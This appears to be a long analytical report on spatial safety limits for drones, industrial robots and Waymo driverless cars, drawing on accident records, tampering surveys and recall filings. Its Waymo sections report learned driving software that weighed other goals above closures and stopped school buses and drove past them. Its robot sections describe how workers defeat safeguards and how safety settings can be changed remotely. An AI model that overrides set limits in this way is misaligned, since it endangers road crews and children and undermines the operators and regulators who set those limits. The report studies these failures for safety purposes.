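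Neither the EU nor the UK generally requires drones to stop themselves from entering no-fly zones. The EU comes closest with its C6 class, intended for some flights beyond the pilot's sight. A C6 drone must be able to stop itself from leaving a volume of airspace that the operator has programmed. The operator sets this volume for one planned flight, and it keeps the drone away from an airport only if the operator has drawn it correctly.

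China goes further, with a mandatory safety standard for small civil drones that requires an electronic fence. The standard, GB 42590-2023, took effect in June 2024. A country can therefore make blocking a legal duty, although the rule's existence does not show how well it works.

### Deterrence, prevention and drones that fly themselves

Where a single entry into a no-fly zone could kill someone, preventing it matters much more than punishing it, because a penalty cannot undo a collision. The drone pilot who hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles went to court, but the plane had already spent days on the ground.

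Blocking flights was not reliable either. NFL stadiums recorded about a dozen drone incursions in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023, according to CSIS, and DJI was blocking flights throughout. Better detection probably accounts for part of the rise. Werfelman also reports that in the 2018 monitoring at Daytona Beach, 6.3% of detections, or about 12 of 190, were in DJI's Restricted Zones. Those pilots may have had unlocking codes, but the figure makes the empty Restricted Zones in Tampa seem less typical.

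Blocking and enforcement would work better together than either does alone. If a block had stopped 80% of the almost 1,600 drones detected at the World Cup, the teams would have had about 320 to deal with, and a larger share of them would have deserved attention. The drawback is that broadcasters and emergency services would have needed a quick way to unlock their drones.

Drones that plan their own routes strengthen the case for prevention. A fine cannot deter a learned controller, so penalties can work only through the people who build, own or supervise the machine. An FBI official quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said that operators are responsible for knowing where restrictions exist. On that principle, someone who tells a drone to film a football match is responsible for its route even if the drone planned it.

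Fines could work well against a delivery company. The FAA can fine companies as well as individuals, and a company that expects fines has a reason to install a geofence and keep its map current. One outdated map could send a whole fleet into the same closed zone, with a fine of up to $75,000 for each violation. But DETER covers only individuals, so the FAA would have to pursue the company through its slower process.

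The incentive is weaker for a private owner of a self-flying camera drone, who usually cannot inspect or retrain its controller. The maker can do both, but if only the owner pays the fine, the maker has little reason to fix the problem unless customers complain or a court holds it liable. A rule requiring the maker to install a block would put the duty on the party able to carry it out.

The FAA is working on Part 108, a set of rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Its 2025 proposal would make the operating company responsible and put a named supervisor in charge of its flights. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

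Finding the responsible person may also become harder. The location in a Remote ID message usually leads police to someone holding a controller, but for a drone that flies itself, it may lead them to an empty launch pad or a control room in another city. Interception could become harder too, because police cannot take over the radio link of a drone that follows a stored route without one.

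## Accidents and defeated safeguards around industrial robots

Most people at risk from an industrial robot work for the company that runs it, and they often have to enter its space to keep it working. Fences, gates and sensors are supposed to stop the robot when someone enters. Accident records show who was hurt and often what they were doing, but rarely whether a safeguard was missing, open or defeated. Factory surveys provide some of that missing information.

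### Deaths and injuries on record

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used reports employers send to OSHA after severe injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, reviewed workplace injury insurance claims. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts accidents in South Korea that injured people doing robot-related tasks.

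| Record | Period | Cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 | 1.6 |
| US severe-injury accidents (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 | 10 |
| Ohio compensation claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 54 |
| South Korean accidents | 2009–2019 | 369 | 34 |

The Ohio figure is large because it includes cuts and bruises. In 85% of those claims, the worker was off work for a week or less.

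At least 24 of the 41 workers in Layne's study died during maintenance. The type of maintenance was recorded in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 the job was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. A limit designed only for normal production therefore doesn't cover the maintenance work during which most of these workers died.

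Clearing a jam or wiping a sensor is dangerous partly because a robot waiting for a signal looks just like one without power. The work itself can trigger the signal, and the robot then resumes its cycle while someone is still beside it.

The records contain much less about safeguards. Ten of the 41 descriptions in Layne's study mention a robot cell, cage or curtain, but he does not say how many were absent, open or defeated. Sanders and colleagues studied 77 accidents. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly resulting in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues conclude that factories need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs.

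### Fenced robots and cobots

Suresh and colleagues found 150 claims involving a caged robot and 336 involving an uncaged one. The other 590 descriptions, more than half of the total, had too little detail to tell. Uncaged robots account for 69% of the claims that could be classified, but this does not show that cages prevent injuries, because nobody knows how many people worked beside each kind.

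Many of the injuries also had little to do with a robot entering someone's space. Contact with an object or equipment accounted for 58% of the claims, while 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

The study classes 815 claims, or 76%, as involving "collaborative" robots, but the label probably means that people were working with or near a robot of some kind, not that the robot was a cobot. The reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences and used the label for applications such as assembly, material handling and welding. The series also begins in 2001, when factories had hardly any cobots. Layne thought that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots.

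Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues identify a case involving speed and separation monitoring. This is almost no evidence that the function is safe, because a three-sentence claim seldom names the safety function in use and there is no count of the robots that have speed and separation monitoring.

### Missing cases and missing exposure

The number of deaths is uncertain. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne, who also worked at NIOSH, thought his keyword search had probably missed some cases. Injury records lack standard codes for robots, so researchers have to search the written descriptions, according to NIOSH, as quoted in Claims Journal (2019). Deaths have continued since Layne's series ended. OSHA's *Accident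 Search Results* include the death of a worker crushed by a spot-welding robot in September 2022.

The injury records have larger gaps. OSHA notes that its severe-injury reports cover only about half of the US workforce. The Ohio data omit injured workers who never file a claim and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Layne found that at least 29 of the 41 deaths were at workplaces with more than 100 employees, so Ohio's records may be weakest where robots are most common.

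Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they lacked reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate injury rates. Fewer factory workers, or more employers insuring themselves, could also have reduced the count.

Deaths in Layne's study stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 over roughly the same time. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell. But a worker's risk depends on the hours spent within a robot's reach, which none of these records measures, and a factory that adds robots may have fewer people working near them.

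The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The South Korean study cites an estimate that the country has more than twice as many robot accidents as other developed countries. Korean factories also rely unusually heavily on robots, so the difference could reflect more robots, more dangerous workplaces or better reporting.

### Two investigated deaths

In 1984 a worker with 15 years of die-casting experience entered the cell of a robot that removed finished parts from a casting machine. He had not shut off the power or locked it out (secured the switch so that nobody could turn the machine back on). The robot crushed him against a steel safety bar. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, he had taken a week of robot training three weeks earlier. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant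 employee*, call this the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, although Layne dates the first such death to 1979.

Measurement, one of the five steps in a spatial limit, failed here. The worker's presence in the forbidden area did not make the robot stop, so the limit depended on him remembering to switch off the power.

In the second case, in Washington State, a warehouse worker was removing debris from a laser-guided driverless forklift when it started again and crushed the worker. The limit on the forklift's movement was lifted without anyone confirming that the worker was clear. A lockout would have prevented this by letting the worker decide when the forklift could restart.

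Layne also summarises a case in which someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck a worker, and another in which a moulding machine began its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In all four cases the robot still had power. Layne doesn't mention anyone defeating a safeguard in any of them, so stronger gate locks might not have saved these workers.

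### German surveys of defeated safeguards

The best evidence on tampering with factory safeguards comes from Germany's accident insurers. It covers many kinds of machines, few of them robots. Their federation, then called HVBG, published the study by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). The researchers counted any action that made a safeguard ineffective. This definition is slightly broader than tampering because it includes cases in which the machine's maker supplied the means.

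In the first part of the study reported in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), 940 people connected with metalworking companies estimated how often workers defeated safeguards. About two-thirds were inspectors or safety specialists. Their average estimate, based on opinion rather than counts, was that 37% of all safeguards were defeated, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

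For the second part, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard or an employee told them about one. They collected 202 cases, mostly on machining centres, presses, and computer-controlled mills and lathes. The cases show how and why tampering happened, but not how common it was. Most of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem. The machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, although Apfeld and colleagues caution that tampering was not necessarily the only cause.

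The insurers' present federation, DGUV, ran another survey between 2020 and 2022. According to its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the 839 respondents estimated that workers defeated safeguards permanently on 10% of machines and temporarily on another 17%. For woodworking and metalworking companies, the combined figure was 40%.

These figures do not establish a trend. The first survey measured the share of safeguards defeated, and the second measured the share of machines tampered with. If every machine has four safeguards and workers defeat one on each, they have defeated 25% of safeguards but tampered with 100% of machines. The share of machines should therefore normally be higher, so the figures of 37% for safeguards in the first survey and 40% for machines in the second could mean that tampering has declined. More than half of the later respondents believed that it had.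 But DGUV recruited them at trade fairs and seminars and through social media, so they may not be typical.

The later survey also asked which safeguards workers defeat.

| Type of safeguard | Respondents who answered "frequently" or "permanently" |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked gates | 45% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats | 15% |

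Apfeld and colleagues had also found that workers seldom defeated laser scanners and light curtains. This is the surveys' closest evidence on speed and separation monitoring, which often uses scanners, and it is mildly encouraging. DGUV attributes the finding to people generally seeing such devices as less of a hindrance. That advantage could disappear if a cobot's scanner halts it whenever someone walks past.

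### Why workers defeat a limit that stops work

In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons given for defeating safeguards concerned time (working faster, pressure to perform or higher output). In the cases inspectors examined, 23% of workers said defeating the safeguard sped up the work. Another 12% said it let them watch the process, and 9% said they could not do the job otherwise. For about 30% to 40% of the machines on which workers had defeated safeguards for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the task with the safeguards working.

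The DGUV respondents said workers most often defeated safeguards to clear faults (named by 63% of respondents), set up or adjust the machine (52%) and repair it (51%). These tasks overlap with those that most often preceded a death in Layne's study.

If a sensor needlessly stops a robot ten times a shift and each restart takes three minutes, the worker loses half an hour. Defeating a safeguard took an average of 12 minutes in the 2006 cases, so the worker would make up that time after avoiding four stops.

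The danger is much harder to notice. If working without the safeguard carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per shift, someone who works 250 shifts a year would have an accident about once in 40 years. Most such workers would take their experience as proof that the machine was safe. But across 1,000 machines that each run 250 shifts a year, the same risk would cause about 25 accidents a year.

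The inspectors' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.2 on average, while the workers rated it at 2.5. More than 80% of the workers did not feel unsafe.

A temporary bypass can also become permanent. When workers had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they left it defeated during automatic running in 69% of cases, although respondents thought that 90% of the changes in the 2006 cases would be quick to reverse. Someone else may then use the machine without knowing that the safeguard is defeated, as 5% of the workers in the study did.

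Employers tolerated the tampering in nearly 60% of the 2006 cases and expected it of their workers in about 14%. In 19 of the 202 cases, the maker's installation or service staff had shown customers how to defeat the safeguard, and in ten cases the maker had supplied the means.

Learned controllers could give workers more reason to defeat safeguards. If a safety filter left a factory robot stuck as often as in the *SafeDojo* experiments, a worker would repeatedly have to enter the robot's space to free it.

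### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to design the machine for the tasks that now require a bypass. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) traces much of the tampering to machines that cannot be set up or checked for faults safely. A maker can add a mode in which the robot moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch, so that the worker can watch the process up close. In the 2006 cases, about 11% of workers asked for a better view of the work and 8% for an additional operating mode. This remedy has the best support because it removes a reason that workers gave for tampering, but neither German survey measured tampering before and after such a change.

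Fewer false stops would also reduce the incentive to defeat safeguards. In the DGUV survey, 72% of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. This was the most support for any measure, but the survey recorded only opinions about what would work. A robot maker would have to show that reducing false stops had not also reduced the number of people detected.

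Manufacturers can also make safeguards harder to defeat. A coded interlock responds only to the matching part on its own gate, so an improvised substitute does not work. About three-quarters of the 2006 cases had required no special tool or other significant effort, which suggests that coding could prevent many casual bypasses. It would do less against a determined maintenance team, or where the manufacturer's own staff help. In the later survey, 21% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard at a customer's site. If the machine still has no safe way to clear a jam, workers may find another way to bypass a stronger interlock.

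Some survey evidence links lax supervision to tampering and accidents. In companies where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. Accidents due to tampering had occurred in 37% of the tolerant companies and 18% of the others. Company size is unlikely to explain the difference in accidents, since tolerance was more common in small companies, which have fewer machines and so would normally have fewer accidents. But an accident investigation may reveal that a manager knew about the tampering, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

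EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that studies occupational risks, reports the same survey's estimate that tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. The 2006 respondents had blamed tampering for nearly a quarter of all work accidents. German insurers recorded about 170,000 machine accidents a year in the late 1990s, and a quarter of those alone would be more than 40,000. Different years and questions may explain part of the gap, but neither figure is a reliable baseline for judging whether a remedy has worked.

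For maintenance on fenced robots, Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area during operation, and shutting down and locking out the power for non-routine work. The investigated deaths support this advice, since all four robots still had power. But some tasks, such as finding out why a gripper keeps dropping parts, require the robot to move. Workers therefore also need a safe slow mode, or they will again have to choose between following the rule and doing the job.

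### Safety settings that someone can change remotely

Many of a robot's limits are set in software, including its top speed, its permitted workspace and the distance at which it stops for a person. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can change the safety settings of some industrial robots over a network.

This kind of tampering is harder to see than a missing guard. If someone cut a cobot's separation distance from 1.2 metres to 0.6, the scanner would still detect people and the robot would still brake, but it might not stop in time. A routine check that the robot reacts to a person would not reveal the change unless the tester measured the distance. Apfeld and colleagues noted in 2006 that their inspectors had probably found more of the visible tampering than of the software changes.

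An employee under pressure to raise output could also use the same access to increase the speed of one robot, or of every robot on the network at once.

ISO 10218:2025 added cybersecurity requirements for threats that could affect a robot's safety. Robots installed under the earlier edition will remain in use for years, and their owners may have to protect them with passwords and restricted network access. Some controllers calculate a short code from the safety settings, which changes if anyone alters them. Comparing that code with the one recorded at installation takes seconds, but it helps only if someone does it regularly and an attacker has not also falsified the display.

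## Driverless cars at closed roads and service-area limits

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of learned controllers working among the public under spatial limits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 of these cars in the United States in November 2026. Its software relies heavily on machine learning, although its recall filings do not separate the learned parts from the hand-written ones. Passengers have little reason or opportunity to defeat the limits, unlike factory workers with a jammed robot, so Waymo's record mostly concerns malfunctions.

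### From the service area to a row of cones

The outermost limit is the service area, a keep-in fence around the roads where a company may offer rides. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves this area. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) shows that an expansion also led the company to ask a second state regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The route planner can enforce the boundary by leaving out every road beyond it, so keeping the car inside does not depend on the learned software.

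Inside the service area, Waymo chooses which types of road its cars may use. In 2025, it began letting its driverless cars use freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It had added Miami and Austin by November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

If Waymo knows that planned roadworks will close a ramp on Sunday night, it can mark the ramp as shut and send cars another way. As with a temporary flight restriction for drones, this works only if the information arrives in time.

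The remaining closures do not appear on any map, such as when a road crew moves its cones across another lane or police hold back traffic after a crash. The car must recognise the closure from cones, signs, flashing lights or an officer's hand signals, and work out which lanes it may still use. Most of Waymo's failures in 2026 involved closures of this kind.

### Phoenix and the Bay Area, April to June 2026

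Waymo reported the first freeway failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The cars did not recognise the signs, but road authorities had planned the closures, so better map data might have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

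On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had again paused freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, leaving passengers without a freeway route to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend.

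In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a construction zone. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started to return them to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

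### California's order of 11 November

Entries into closed lanes resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

Two incidents in the Bay Area prompted California to ban Waymo's cars from state freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back the traffic behind them on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a maneuver called a traffic break, when a Waymo car tried to get around them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A video of the attempt spread widely on social media.

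On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incidents had come after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries. The DMV therefore imposed the ban partly because those earlier measures had failed.

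Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. By 17 November, when the order became public, it had also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California halt as the state's second of the year. Including the restriction after the Phoenix entries, this was at least the third time in 2026 that Waymo had limited freeway driving in any market.

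On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy on 30 November. Until it has one, it is keeping the cars off freeways but still running them on ordinary streets. California's order stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

The other recall concerned police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An order to stay put still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer, so the car has to remember the order as well as recognise it. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November, before it filed the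 recall.

### The recalls compared

Waymo has also recalled its cars over school buses and floods, which create temporary limits too. Drivers must stay behind a stopped school bus until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds back.

| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off too early at stopped school buses | Gave staying still priority over clearing the way |
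| 1 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed, then drove into standing water | Tightened weather limits and updated maps as an interim measure |
| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Improved recognition, changed priorities and reduced speed |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Kept cars off freeways; no final fix by 30 November |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Improved the response to manual traffic control |

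The school-bus failure shows that a car can detect a limit and still break it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars slowed or stopped for the bus. Some then calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The feature that made cars clear the way already existed, but it began to cause this behaviour only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.

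The May freeway entries had a similar cause, as the software prioritised other hazards over the construction zone. In both cases, another consideration outweighed the closure or the bus. A safety filter with an absolute rule against passing a stopped school bus would have prevented the school bus failure, because the car had already detected the bus. The filter would not have helped a car that failed to recognise a construction zone.

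An absolute rule against entering closed lanes would also cause trouble. Entering one may be the only way to avoid a swerving lorry, and police sometimes wave traffic through them. Each exception requires the car to judge the situation, and the present software makes mistakes in those judgements.

NHTSA is now reviewing Waymo's school-bus fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had completed the fix in November 2025. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect. The first known incident came only eight weeks before Waymo completed the fix, while NHTSA opened its query almost a year after. If the count covers that whole period, a fix that cut the weekly rate by three-quarters would still leave about 60% of incidents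 after it.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on NHTSA's filing. Violations could still have occurred, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it.

### Permanent and temporary limits

None of these five recalls concerned a car that had left its service area. Some cars may still have done so, since one that strayed outside without hitting anything might never cause a recall. Departures are probably rare, though, because the car does not have to recognise the boundary from anything on the street.

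Waymo also stopped all freeway driving when its cars failed to recognise closed lanes. It responded similarly to floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The interim remedy used weather limits and maps, so the cars depended less on their own ability to assess the water.

Regulators have the same broad controls. The California DMV can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive when public safety requires it. It can also withdraw permission altogether. Cruise, another driverless-car company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

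Broad limits are easier to enforce than narrow ones, but they also stop many more useful trips. To keep its cars out of a few closed lanes, Waymo stopped all freeway trips in five metropolitan areas. Some of those trips will move to ordinary streets, where they take longer and the cars encounter more pedestrians and junctions. The ban protects road crews, but it is unclear whether it reduces injuries overall.

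Permanent limits are also easier to obey because a route planner can avoid a mapped closure before the trip starts, while a car that has to recognise a closure on the road needs room to react. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 85 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 16 metres from 25 mph. It therefore made sense for the June update to slow the cars even when it was only possible that they were in a construction zone.

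Once one car has driven into a temporarily closed lane, the company can mark the lane as shut for the rest of the fleet. But the cars share software, so whatever confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Of the 24 freeway entries counted in the June filing and in Rivers's account, 18 happened on four days. Seven cars entered construction lanes on 18 May alone, so either the warning did not spread fast enough or the cars arrived too close together for it to help.

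It is not clear whether the June update reduced the entries. There were at least 13 in April and May and 11 in October and November, but the fleet grew in between, and the number of closures the cars encountered probably changed too.

### Crash rates and obedience to boundaries

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars seldom hurt people. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

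These crash figures do not measure how well the cars obey boundaries. The 11 autumn entries caused no collisions, so a crash count would not include them, and the analysis ended in June, before they happened. A car can also crash where it is allowed to drive. Federal agencies are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and Claims Journal's account does not suggest that the car had entered a closed area.

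Even violations that injure people could barely change the overall reduction in crashes. If comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 180, the cars would have had 82% fewer. If they then injured road workers in five more crashes, the workers would have good reason to object, but the reduction would still be 81.5%.

Waymo could reply that injuries are what matter, and that a car in the wrong place can still avoid hitting anyone. It argued similarly in the school-bus filing, which notes that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance still worked fully as they passed the buses. This argument is reasonable for average risk but less convincing for a construction zone, where a worker may step out from behind a truck or the road surface may be missing, and where workers rely on the closure to keep traffic away.

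Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to show that an entry is safe. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per entry, at the 95% confidence level. Several happened on the same day, probably under similar conditions, so the eleven provide less evidence than independent entries would.

The rate at which the cars disobey closures is the number of entries divided by the number of closures they met. Fortune puts Waymo's service at more than half a million rides a week, which suggests roughly one entry for every 260,000 rides between 1 October and 9 November, but most of those rides never came near a closed freeway lane. If the cars met 1,000 such closures, they entered 1.1% of them, and if they met 100,000, about 0.01%. Laboratory violation rates have the opposite weakness, because every run includes the obstacle.

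Comparing the cars with people would need the same calculation, since human drivers also enter roadworks and illegally pass school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the filing does not give the rates. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the cars are worse than people at obeying closures or whether their violations are just more likely to be caught on camera and noticed by regulators.

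### What carries over to drones and factory robots

Waymo works under unusually favourable conditions. It has detailed maps of its service area and remote staff who can help a car in trouble. It also owns every car, so it can install updates itself, whereas DJI depended on its customers to install them. Waymo's school-bus fix reached all 3,067 cars in 12 days.

Single ownership also makes enforcement simpler. California had to restrict only one company's permits to take thousands of cars off its freeways. The same approach could work for a delivery company's drones, but not for camera drones with many separate owners.

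Fixed limits should work well for factory robots too, because a factory also controls the map and can add a physical fence. They work less well for privately owned drones, whose owners can get around them.

Difficulty recognising closures matters most for machines that must work out a boundary from what they see. A drone normally receives a closed zone as coordinates, and a cobot's scanner can stop the robot without identifying what has come close. A household robot told to stay out of a room while the floor is wet has a problem much more like Waymo's, and it probably has no remote staff to help.

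Conflicts between goals can affect any of these machines. A warehouse robot trained to keep aisles clear could move out of a forklift's way and into an area a worker just taped off, much as Waymo's cars drove past school buses to avoid blocking them. Waymo's failure appeared after an update to a different part of the software, so the robot's maker would need to retest the robot's spatial limits after every update, even those not meant to affect them.
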